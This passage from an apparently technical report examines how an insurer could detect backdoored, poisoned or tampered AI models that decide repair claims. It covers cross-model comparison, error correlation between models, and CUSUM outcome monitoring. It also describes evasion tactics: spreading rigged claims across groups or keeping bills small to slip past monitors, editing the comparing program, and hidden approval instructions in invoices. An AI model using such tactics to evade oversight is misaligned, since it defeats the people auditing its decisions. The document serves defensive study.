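| Costliest tenth, with two other models disagreeing | 20 | 8 | 29% | 3 |

An attacker who knew about the ranking could keep each bill small, but would then have to rig more claims to make the same money, which would raise the overall count.

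The insurer can stop the payments long before it has statistical evidence of an attack. Its auditors already recheck 500 random claims a day and see an altered one about every two days. If they used 410 of those reviews for the mismatches and held payment until they finished, they would see all 10 altered claims every day, at no extra staff cost. The other 90 reviews should stay random, since the mismatches don't include mistakes that all the models make. The auditors might correct the altered claims for months without realising there was an attack, because they would also be overturning about 200 ordinary errors a day.

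### Which model is wrong

A mismatch between two models doesn't by itself show which one is wrong. Either model may be compromised or have made an ordinary error, or the claim may be one that experts would dispute. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a comparison of two models. The comparison produces a queue of cases for people to review, but doesn't establish that either model is right.

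Many mismatches between models probably come from arguable cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested 13 models on texts that people had also classified. In the more reliable studies, the models' average agreement with a human classifier fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on texts the humans disagreed on. The models also disagreed more with each other on those texts. A mismatch over a routine bumper replacement is therefore more suspicious than one over a disputed total loss.

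A third model's vote doesn't guarantee a correct decision. In *LLMs as a Jury*, unanimous panels were wrong on 23% of the questions they answered in one science test and 30% in a broader knowledge test.

If the insurer reruns the claim on a reference model and that model also approves the disputed bill, the insurer can rule out tampering by the host, but not an ordinary error or a backdoor in the approved model.

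### Comparing generated code

Two uncompromised models asked for the same program rarely write identical code, so *Beyond Trusting Trust* (McDanel, 2025) proposes comparing their programs by probability rather than by exact match. The paper builds on Ken Thompson's 1984 demonstration that a compromised compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, can add malicious behaviour that does not appear in the source code. McDanel is concerned that a compromised language model could do something similar when it writes code.

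Several models answer the same request. Each of the other models then reads candidate *c*ᵢ, which consists of the tokens *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on. The average log-probability that model *M*ⱼ gives those tokens is

*L*(*c*ᵢ, *M*ⱼ) = (1/|*c*ᵢ|) Σₖ log *P*(*w*ₖ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₖ₋₁, *M*ⱼ),

where |*c*ᵢ| is the number of tokens. With *n* models, the candidate's score is

score(*c*ᵢ) = −(1/(*n* − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ *L*(*c*ᵢ, *M*ⱼ).

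A low score means the other models assign the code a high probability, and the system uses the candidate with the lowest score. If one model has inserted something malicious, the others should assign it a low probability.

McDanel did not test the proposal, which assumes that the models don't share the same hidden flaw and that the malicious part is large relative to the whole program. The second assumption is a serious limitation. If 10 tokens in a 1,000-token program are malicious and each lowers the log-probability by 8, the score rises by only 0.08, which ordinary differences in style could easily hide. The score also favours common code, some of which is insecure.

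Gorbett and Jana tested nearly the same score on honest errors by having one model read another's answers. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, the score's average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty. The score was less effective when both models made the same error. They left code to future work.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, ran the closest relevant experiment. Their method compares two models one token at a time. If the suspect model gives a token probability *P* and the other model gives it *P*ᵣₑ𝒻, the suspicion score is

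*s* = *P* / *P*ᵣₑ𝒻.

When *s* reaches 20, the method discards the token and uses the checking model's choice. It checks each token separately, so a short malicious passage isn't averaged out over a long program. In a test with a backdoor that inserted a harmless line of code as a stand-in for malicious code, the method cut the attack's success rate from 45% to zero. The rate stayed at or below 5% when the checking model had a backdoor from a different attacker, which gives some support to the argument about uncorrelated loyalties. Generation took about 1.3 times as long on average across the five attacks tested. The suspect models were small by current standards, the planted line was crude, and both models had to split text into tokens the same way. A subtler backdoor that left out a security check might not produce any improbable tokens.

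### The comparing program and the shared input

However many models the insurer uses, one program usually collects their answers and decides what happens next. An attacker who can edit that program doesn't need to alter any model. One added line could skip the comparison for certain garages, or widen the tolerance for them, so that the models' disagreements never reach a reviewer.

The insurer should sign the comparing program like any other approved file and include it in the attestation. It should also store every model's answer in the decision record, so that its auditors can repeat the comparison with a separate program. Each day, it can also submit a few invented claims that the models are known to disagree on, using real garages' names, and check that each one reaches a reviewer. deVadoss and Artzt describe a more elaborate alternative in which the models' own software exchanges signed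 votes and no central program decides. That requires at least four models and several rounds of messages per claim.

The models also share the claim documents. If a garage writes 14 hours of labour on an invoice for a four-hour job, every model reads 14. Every model also receives the same wrong text if an attacker changes the software that turns scanned invoices into text. The insurer can reduce this second risk by giving each model text from a different conversion program, or by having one model read the original image.

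An invoice might also contain hidden instructions to approve the claim. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a majority vote withstands a change to the input if most of the models would individually have kept the same verdict. In its experiments, combining models made AI judges more robust. But an instruction that works on two of the insurer's three models decides the vote, and if it works on all three, there is no mismatch to review.

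## How independent the models are

The insurer can catch ordinary mistakes if its models get different claims wrong, but to catch a compromised model it needs other models that the same attacker hasn't reached. Many studies have measured shared mistakes and found a lot of them. In one test, nine models carried about as much information as two independent voters. There is much less evidence on shared compromise, and a test for shared mistakes won't reveal it.

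### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, a computer runs them all, and a vote decides the output. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together on one input in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the failures are independent.

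Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

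Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But failures coincided much more often than they should have, and on some inputs eight programs failed together. If program *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ and failures are independent, the chance that two or more programs fail on the same input is

*P* = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢ) − Σᵢ *p*ᵢ Πⱼ≠ᵢ (1 − *p*ⱼ).

Multiplying *P* by a million gives the expected number of coincident failures. The actual number was so much higher that Knight and Leveson rejected the independence assumption.

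Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing the work inaccurately. Later evidence is more mixed. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which better training and a more stable specification led to far fewer coincident failures.

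Almeida and colleagues also describe the standard explanation, by Eckhardt and Lee, which is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a given input. Two programs written separately then both fail with probability

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose each of the insurer's models is wrong on 1% of easy claims and 51% of hard ones, and 2% of claims are hard. Each model is then wrong on 2% overall. If their errors were independent, two models would both be wrong on 4 of the day's 10,000 claims, but the hard claims raise that to about 53.

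Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to programs from different development processes, where the covariance between the two processes' failure rates replaces the variance. If each process produces programs that tend to fail on inputs the other's programs handle well, the covariance is negative and the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would. This is the best theoretical reason to choose models from different developers, but it applies only if those models tend to fail on different claims.

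### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment in June with AI agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of those 48 programs, 27 never failed on the million test inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently, a difference of about 29 standard deviations.

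The most common mistake was geometric. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so a program needs to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. Agents from several companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three programming languages.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three, averaged over all 17,296 possible groups. However, more than half of the 387 comes from one program that failed on 10,469 inputs, and two sound programs can easily outvote it. Voting did little about the common faults. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because two programs that fail on the same input outvote a third that gets it right.

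In a broader study with similar results, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the share of that gain was below 30%. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

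### Agreement when both models are wrong

Two accurate models agree on most cases simply because both are right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of how alike their mistakes are. A better one is the agreement rate when both err:

*A* = (cases where both give the same wrong answer) / (cases where both are wrong).

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, for every pair of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On HELM, with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with about 33% if wrong answers were chosen at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 12.7% at random.

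Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. A shared base architecture added nearly 8 points on Hugging Face. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than the company. According to the fitted statistical model, two AI models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong, even if they come from different companies. An insurer that picks the two most accurate models is therefore likely to get two that make similar mistakes.

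Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task much closer to deciding claims. They compared each model's ratings with a human's. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, because an odd human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

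Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score that adjusts for accuracy:

κ = (*c*ₒᵦₛ − *c*ₑₓₚ) / (1 − *c*ₑₓₚ).

Here *c*ₒᵦₛ is the probability that two models choose the same answer, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option. *c*ₑₓₚ is the value expected for independent models of the same accuracy. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent ones would. Goel and colleagues likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

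They also had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of that correlation reflects accuracy, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after they controlled for accuracy. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a Llama model correct on 67%, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. This is another reason for the insurer to have its second model decide each claim without seeing the first model's answer.

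*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found the same pattern in a small test of later models on 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about five expected by chance. The overlap with Claude Opus 4.7 was smaller and could have been due to chance. Asking one model repeatedly is also no substitute for asking a second model. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

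### The effective number of votes

Correlated errors reduce what each extra model adds. Suppose *k* models vote, each vote has variance σ², and every pair of models has error correlation φ. The variance of the average vote is

(σ²/*k*)·[1 + (*k* − 1)φ].

With *n* independent votes it would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes,

*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ].

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families. On 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the average correlation was 0.391, so

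*n* = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

If the insurer's three models had the same correlation, they would be worth about 1.7 independent votes. Adding more models could not raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If errors were independent, around 0.02% would have been wrong.

Using models from different companies lowered the correlation only slightly. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Kohli deliberately included ambiguous questions and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, which might make the models look more alike than they are on clear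 cases. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

Legal questions are closer to an insurer's work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A few of the hardest questions were flawed or referred to documents that the models didn't have.

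The table compares these results with what voting would achieve if the models' errors were independent. The first four rows show Kohli's tests. The last figure in the Colombian row is a rough calculation from the models' average accuracy of 75%.

| Test | Models | Best single model | Majority vote | Majority vote with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
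| SNLI (the same task with other texts) | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (which explanation fits better?) | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (which answer is better?) | 9 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% | About 98% |

The comparison with the best single model is a little unfair to voting, because finding the best model requires testing them all on cases with known answers. The Colombian panel also included some weak models, the worst scoring 57.7%. Still, an insurer that can test its models beforehand would probably make fewer ordinary errors by using the best one than by letting a mixed panel vote.

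### Claims that every model gets wrong

Pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models are wrong at once. If three models are each wrong on 20 of 1,000 claims, and each pair is wrong together on five, those five could be the same for every pair. All three models would then be wrong on the same five claims, and those wrong decisions would cause no mismatch. Or each pair could share a different five, so that at least one model is right on every claim and every wrong decision causes a mismatch. The error rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

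In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so no method of choosing among their answers could score above 94.8%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on about 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate of shared failure could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

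The form of the question also affects how often every model is wrong. Chen found no multiple-choice science question that every model got wrong, but when the models had to write their own answers to 79 of those questions, all of them failed on the same 10. Five language models graded the written answers, so mistakes shared by the graders could have affected that count. A repair estimate is more like a written answer than a multiple-choice one, so the insurer should expect some claims on which every model is wrong. Many of these claims would still cause a mismatch, because the models may give different wrong amounts.

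### Why shared mistakes can help to expose tampering

For detecting a compromised model, shared mistakes are less of a problem than they sound. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an exact formula for how often two models accept the same false statement. It works equally well for any kind of error. If the models' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability

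*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ·√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)]·√[*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

Suppose each of the insurer's two models is wrong on 2% of claims. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4 claims a day and they disagree on about 390. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, both are wrong on about 80 claims a day and they disagree on about 240. The insurer then misses about 76 more ordinary mistakes a day, but the attacker's 10 claims are easier to detect because there are fewer mismatches. It takes about three weeks instead of five for the excess mismatches to reach three standard deviations.

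The attacker needs to tamper with a model only for inflated bills that the model would otherwise reject. A second model is more likely to reject those bills too if its mistakes are similar to the first model's. Suppose each model, when untampered, wrongly approves 20% of inflated bills. Of the inflated bills that the first would have rejected, the second approves 20% if their errors are independent, but about 12% if the correlation between their errors is 0.39.

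The reference model is the extreme case. It makes all the same mistakes as the approved model, so it produces hardly any ordinary mismatches, but it also has any backdoor that was in the approved model. The insurer therefore needs a model from another developer that the same person is unlikely to have tampered with. Low error correlation doesn't establish this, because two models can make very different mistakes on ordinary claims and still respond to the same trigger. Models that nobody has tampered with can also make nearly all the same mistakes, because the same claims are hard to assess correctly.

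### How one attacker could reach several models

Several developers could collect the same poisoned public text. For example, other companies could have collected the malicious text that reached DeepSeek R1. Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed to poison a model hardly depends on its size, so the same few documents might affect both large and small models. But those experiments used one team's training methods, and another company's filtering could remove the documents.

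Two models can also share a backdoor more directly, through a common base model. If two suppliers fine-tune the same backdoored model, both products may contain the backdoor, since safety training has failed to remove backdoors in several experiments. The customer may not know that the products are related. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated link between the two. This doesn't prove a common origin, and there is no suggestion that either model was compromised, but an insurer would gain very little from using one to check the other.

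Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output, could pass on a loyalty or another trait. If the first model's answers openly favour someone, the second can learn to do the same from them. The trait might also pass through data that seems unrelated. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which a model was told to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and to continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats, though the data never mentioned them. Researchers have seen this effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen and Gemma models.

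There are several reasons to doubt that subliminal learning could spread a secret loyalty between companies' models. The effect didn't appear in the original experiments, published in 2025, when the two models had different base models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, the adapter technique, which would limit it to models trained that way. A fondness for cats is also much simpler than a rule about which garages' bills to approve. A backdoor that needs a trigger would be even harder to pass on through ordinary examples, because the first model would behave normally unless the trigger happened to appear in its prompts.

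One hosting company or reseller can affect every model it serves, whoever developed them. The 11 endpoints that failed Zhang and colleagues' identity test came from no more than three resellers. A host could also alter the chat template of every model it serves, using the technique that Fogel and colleagues tested on 18 models. Researchers often send everything through one company, as Manrique and colleagues did when they reached all 15 of their models through OpenRouter. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but an insurer that did the same would be relying on one company not to alter any of the votes. The insurer has a similar weakness internally if all its models share a system prompt, because a contractor who can edit that prompt can bias every model with one sentence.

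A shared host and a shared prompt are the easiest of these weaknesses to fix and take the least skill to exploit, so the insurer should fix them before addressing distillation.

### Measuring independence on the insurer's own claims

Correlations measured on science questions may not apply to repair bills, so the insurer should run its own test before relying on a second model:

1. Collect about 5,000 past claims for which auditors have established the right decision without seeing any model's answer.
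2. Run each candidate model on all of them, using the prompt and settings it would have in service.
3. Count how often each model is wrong, how often each pair is wrong together, and how often all of them are.
4. Give each candidate about 200 invented bills, inflated in the ways that an attacker would find profitable, and count how many it approves.
5. List each model's base model, any models whose output its developer trained it on, and every company and employee able to change its files, prompt or answers.
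6. Repeat the test whenever one of the models changes.

Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 questions, but the models tested got roughly 30% of those questions wrong, or about 60 errors each. At a 2% error rate, the insurer would need 3,000 claims to see as many errors. Its auditors recheck 500 claims a day, so they could recheck 5,000 in ten days.

For step 3, Nogueira and colleagues compare the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. If models *i* and *j* are wrong on *F*ᵢ and *F*ⱼ of *T* claims, and both are wrong on *O* of them, then

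*E* = *F*ᵢ*F*ⱼ/*T* and *Z* = (*O* − *E*)/√*V*,

where *V* = *F*ᵢ*F*ⱼ(*T* − *F*ᵢ)(*T* − *F*ⱼ) / [*T*²(*T* − 1)].

Suppose each model is wrong on 100 of the 5,000 claims. If their errors were independent, they would share two on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. If they share 40, *Z* is about 27 and the error correlation is about 0.39, so the two models together are worth about 1.4 independent votes. Nogueira and colleagues analyse ordinary and edge cases separately, because a few very hard cases can dominate the result. The insurer could likewise analyse routine repairs separately from disputed total losses.

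When two models both err on a plain "approve" or "reject" decision, they always agree because there is only one wrong answer, so their agreement rate on these errors doesn't help show whether they are independent. The rate is informative for amounts. If two models repeatedly produce the same wrong figure, to the cent, they may well have a common origin, and the insurer should treat them as one model until their developers can explain the matching errors.

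Even if none of the 5,000 claims defeats every model, the true rate could be as high as 0.06%, or six claims a day, at 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli argue more generally in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify an assumption of independence where extremely low failure rates are required. An insurer can tolerate six wrong claims a day more easily than an aircraft designer can tolerate a comparable uncertainty.

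Gorbett, Shaham and Jana offer a way to detect some of the errors two models share when the right decisions aren't known. The tester gives both models two statements, exactly one of which is true, such as "the labour charge is above the standard rate" and "the labour charge is at or below the standard rate". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, because each has accepted the false one. The method can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

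The same researchers found that the least correlated pair isn't always the best choice, because a less accurate model can cancel out the benefit of making different mistakes. In one set of tests, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted 8.9% of false statements, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. For detecting tampering, the number of inflated bills a candidate rejects in step 4 is a better guide than error correlation. If it rejects 160 of the 200, the insurer should expect it to flag about eight of the attacker's 10 claims each day.

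Steps 1 to 4 can't detect a backdoor that two models share, unless the test claims happen to contain the trigger. Only the list in step 5 addresses this risk, and it depends on suppliers being honest about where their models came from. If two candidates reject about the same number of inflated bills, the insurer should choose the one whose list shares fewer entries with the first model's.

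## Monitoring outcomes for anomalies

If two models share a backdoor, they may agree on every rigged claim, but the money still goes to a garage that should not have received it. An outcome anomaly occurs when decisions or their later results depart from the expected rate or pattern. The insurer can look for one without accessing the model or knowing how anyone tampered with it, but detection can take a lot of data. The insurer's auditors would need more than two years to notice 10 altered claims a day in the overall error rate. If all 10 came from one small group of garages, and the insurer kept a separate count for that group, the same audits would reveal them in about three weeks.

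### What to watch

| What the insurer counts | When it knows | Attack that would show up | Honest cause of the same change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals and rejections in each group of claims | At once, for every claim | Rejecting claims from one postcode | A different mix of claims |
| Decisions that auditors overturn | Within days, for audited claims | Any attack whose results the auditors recognise as wrong | Stricter auditors |
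| Cost of similar repairs | When it pays | Approving inflated bills | Dearer parts |
| Complaints and repeat repairs | After weeks or months | Wrongful rejections, or payment for work that nobody did | A bad batch of parts |
| Money received by each garage, owner and bank account | When it pays | Any attack that pays the same people repeatedly | One garage taking over another |

The rate of mismatches between models is one more series to watch.

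Approval rates are the easiest outcome to monitor because they don't need an auditor, but monitoring them can miss the attack in the example. A postcode's approval rate falls if a model has learned to reject claims from there, but if the model has learned to approve inflated bills from certain garages, their approval rates may look normal, because honest garages also get most of their bills approved. However, the average cost of a bumper repair at those garages would rise.

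### Setting a baseline

The baseline is the rate the insurer would expect without tampering. A baseline taken from the system's own history can't reveal a backdoor that was there from the first day, because that history includes the rigged decisions. The insurer can instead use decisions by people or by an earlier model, or compare similar garages with each other over the same weeks.

A baseline also needs a lot of data. In 90 days the auditors check 45,000 claims. If they overturn 2%, the standard error of that rate is about 0.07 percentage points. The attacker's 10 claims a day raise the rate by only about 0.1 points, so an error in the baseline could easily hide the attack or be mistaken for one.

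Setting the baseline a little high to avoid false alarms lets an attacker add some wrong decisions undetected. If the true rate is 2% and the insurer treats anything up to 2.2% as normal, an attacker can add 20 wrong decisions a day without exceeding that limit.

The expected rate also depends on the mix of claims, because auditors overturn more decisions on disputed total losses than on windscreens. Hospitals have the same problem when they compare surgeons whose patients differ. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgical performance, describes a solution that gives each case its own expected probability *p*ₜ. Applied to claims, the score for each audited decision is

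ln[*R* / (1 − *p*ₜ + *R*·*p*ₜ)] if the auditors overturn it, and

ln[1 / (1 − *p*ₜ + *R*·*p*ₜ)] if they uphold it,

where *R* is the increase in the odds that the insurer wants to detect. With *R* = 2, an overturned windscreen decision with an expected probability of 0.5% scores 0.69. An overturned total loss with an expected probability of 10% scores 0.60, because it is less surprising. The insurer should calculate the expected probabilities without using the model it is monitoring, or a tampered model could influence its own baseline.

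### The cumulative-sum rule

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up these scores and never lets the total fall below zero:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ).

The monitor raises an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. Resetting *S* to zero whenever it would become negative keeps a long run of good results from hiding a later deterioration. In the simplest version, every claim has the same normal overturn rate *p*₀, and the insurer chooses the raised rate *p*₁ that it wants to detect. The score *x*ₜ is then ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) for an overturned decision and ln[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)] for an upheld one.

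Suppose the insurer wants to detect a rise in the share of overturned decisions from 2% to 4%. Each overturned decision adds 0.693 to the sum and each upheld one subtracts 0.0206, so one overturned decision offsets about 34 upheld ones. At the normal 2% rate, there are 49 upheld decisions for every overturned one, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. At 4%, there are only 24, so the sum rises over time.

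According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), a threshold of *h* gives an average time to a false alarm of at least e^*h*. If the insurer wants an average of at least 100,000 audited claims between false alarms, or 200 days at 500 claims a day, it can set *h* = ln(100,000) ≈ 11.5.

The average delay in detecting a real rise is roughly *h*/*D*, where

*D* = *p*₁·ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁)·ln[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]

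is the average evidence from each audited claim after the rise, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a rise from 2% to 4%, *D* is 0.00793, and the delay is 11.5/0.00793, or about 1,450 audited claims. That is three days' work. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the method to errors in AI-written text, explains that no rule can do much better when false alarms have to be this rare.

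*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that as the alarm threshold rises, false alarms become exponentially rarer, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to the threshold. If the insurer raised the threshold enough to make false alarms ten times rarer, detection would take about 290 more audited claims, or 14 more hours.

CUSUM charts can also detect changes in quite rare events. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* retrospectively applied one to routine records of newborns with low Apgar scores (a quick rating of a baby's condition at birth). The normal rate was 0.44%. There were 27 cases in the year, ten more than expected, and the chart signalled the rise.

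### When the size of the rise is unknown

A chart set up to detect a rate of 4% detects smaller rises poorly. If the true rate goes up to 2.5%, the sum still falls on average, because it rises on average only when the rate is above about 2.9%. It would then reach the threshold only through a chance run of overturned decisions.

The insurer can run several charts, each set for a different raised rate, and sound an alarm when their weighted average is high enough. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) proves a false-alarm guarantee for such a mixture, using charts that multiply evidence instead of adding logarithms. If the alarm sounds when the weighted average reaches *A*, the average time to a false alarm is at least *A* cases, and the probability of one within the first *m* cases is at most *m*/*A*.

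Detecting a rise takes only modestly more audited claims when its size is unknown. With ten equally weighted charts, any one of them can trigger the alarm alone if its evidence is ten times as strong as a single chart would need. If one of the ten is set for 4%, detecting a rise to 4% would take about 1,740 audited claims instead of 1,450.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, uses a related monitor for a fixed number of cases *H*. After *t* cases, of which *K* went wrong, the evidence is

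*M*ₜ = (1/*H*) Σⱼ (*r*ⱼ/*p*₀)^*K* · [(1 − *r*ⱼ)/(1 − *p*₀)]^(*t* − *K*),

where the *r*ⱼ are *H* rates spaced evenly between *p*₀ and 1. An alarm sounds when *M* reaches 1/α. If the true rate never exceeds *p*₀, the chance of any false alarm over the whole period is at most α. Unlike a CUSUM, this monitor doesn't reset, so a long honest period can delay the alarm if an attack starts late.

### Ten altered claims among 10,000

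The attacker raises the insurer's error rate from 2% to about 2.1%. Even if the auditors recognise every altered claim they see, each audited claim adds only about 0.000025 units of evidence. A chart set for exactly the raised rate would need roughly 470,000 audited claims to detect the change. At 500 audits a day, that would take over two and a half years, during which the attacker would collect on more than 9,000 claims.

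If all 10 altered claims fall in a group of 50 claims a day, such as the bills from one small chain of garages, the share of wrong decisions in that group rises from 2% to 21.6%. Auditors who check every claim in the group need about 34 claims to detect the rise, which is less than a day's worth.

The insurer doesn't know which group to watch, so it might keep 1,000 overlapping charts, grouping claims by garage, region, type of repair and so on, with each claim counted in about five of them. More charts mean more false alarms. To compensate, the insurer can raise the threshold by ln(1,000), or about 6.9, which increases the number of audited claims needed in the group from 34 to about 54.

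The first row of the table uses the original threshold and a single chart for all claims. The other rows use the higher threshold and a separate chart for each group.

| Where the 10 altered claims fall | Share overturned there | Audited claims needed | Time with random audits of 5% | Time if auditors check every claim there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere among 10,000 | 2.1% | 470,000 | 2.6 years | 47 days |
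| Ten groups of 50, one claim in each | 4.0% | 2,400 in a group | 2.6 years | 48 days |
| Two groups of 50, five claims in each | 11.8% | 158 in a group | 63 days | 3 days |
| One group of 50 | 21.6% | 54 | 22 days | About a day |

Splitting the existing audit results by group would therefore cut the detection delay from years to about three weeks without extra audits, as long as the attack is concentrated. An attacker who spreads the claims over ten groups would undo nearly all of that reduction.

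If the 10,000 claims divide into 200 groups of 50, the insurer could also use its 500 daily audits to check every claim in ten randomly chosen groups, with a different ten each day. It would cover all the groups in 20 days. When it reached the affected group, the auditors would overturn about 11 decisions instead of the usual one.

These figures are approximate averages, and they depend on how often the auditors recognise altered claims. If the auditors recognise only half of them, the single group needs about 160 audited claims instead of 54. A garage that forges its supporting photographs might deceive the auditors every time.

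Even high thresholds produce some false alarms. English hospitals receive alerts when a CUSUM chart shows unusually many deaths. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* estimates that chance alone could have produced one in five of these alerts.

### Cheating at two poker sites

Outcome statistics helped expose hidden access to software at two sister online poker sites, Absolute Poker and UltimateBet. People connected with the sites could see other players' face-down cards. HeraldNet's *Cheating plagues online gambling sites* (2008) reports that former employees had secretly put a back door into UltimateBet's software. The company that bought the site in 2006 said its checks before the purchase hadn't found the back door, but an outside investigator said there had been no technical checks.

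Players noticed that a few accounts won far too often for how recklessly they played. One player compared a suspect account at UltimateBet with accounts that had played a similar number of hands, according to Consumerist's *UltimateBet Poker Site Admits Players Cheated, But Won't Name Names* (2008). Such a peer baseline works even if the cheating began long before anyone kept records. CBS News' *How Online Gamblers Unmasked Cheaters* (2008) reports that a player put one cheater's winnings about 15 standard deviations above the average.

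The statistics showed that something was wrong, but identifying the culprit required other records. In the Absolute Poker case, the company accidentally sent a player a file that included every card dealt in thousands of games. The file also listed an internet address, which the players traced to an employee.

The case shows how much a monitor can miss when some accounts are exempt. UltimateBet's managers admitted to reporters that the winning accounts' statistics should have prompted an investigation, but those accounts had VIP status and got less scrutiny. An insurer that exempts its preferred garages from audits would be making the same mistake. The cheating at UltimateBet lasted from June 2003 to December 2007 and involved 23 accounts with 117 usernames, according to the regulator's final report, quoted in Card Player's *Kahnawake Issues Final Report on Online Poker Scandal*. The site's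 owner had to repay over $22 million.

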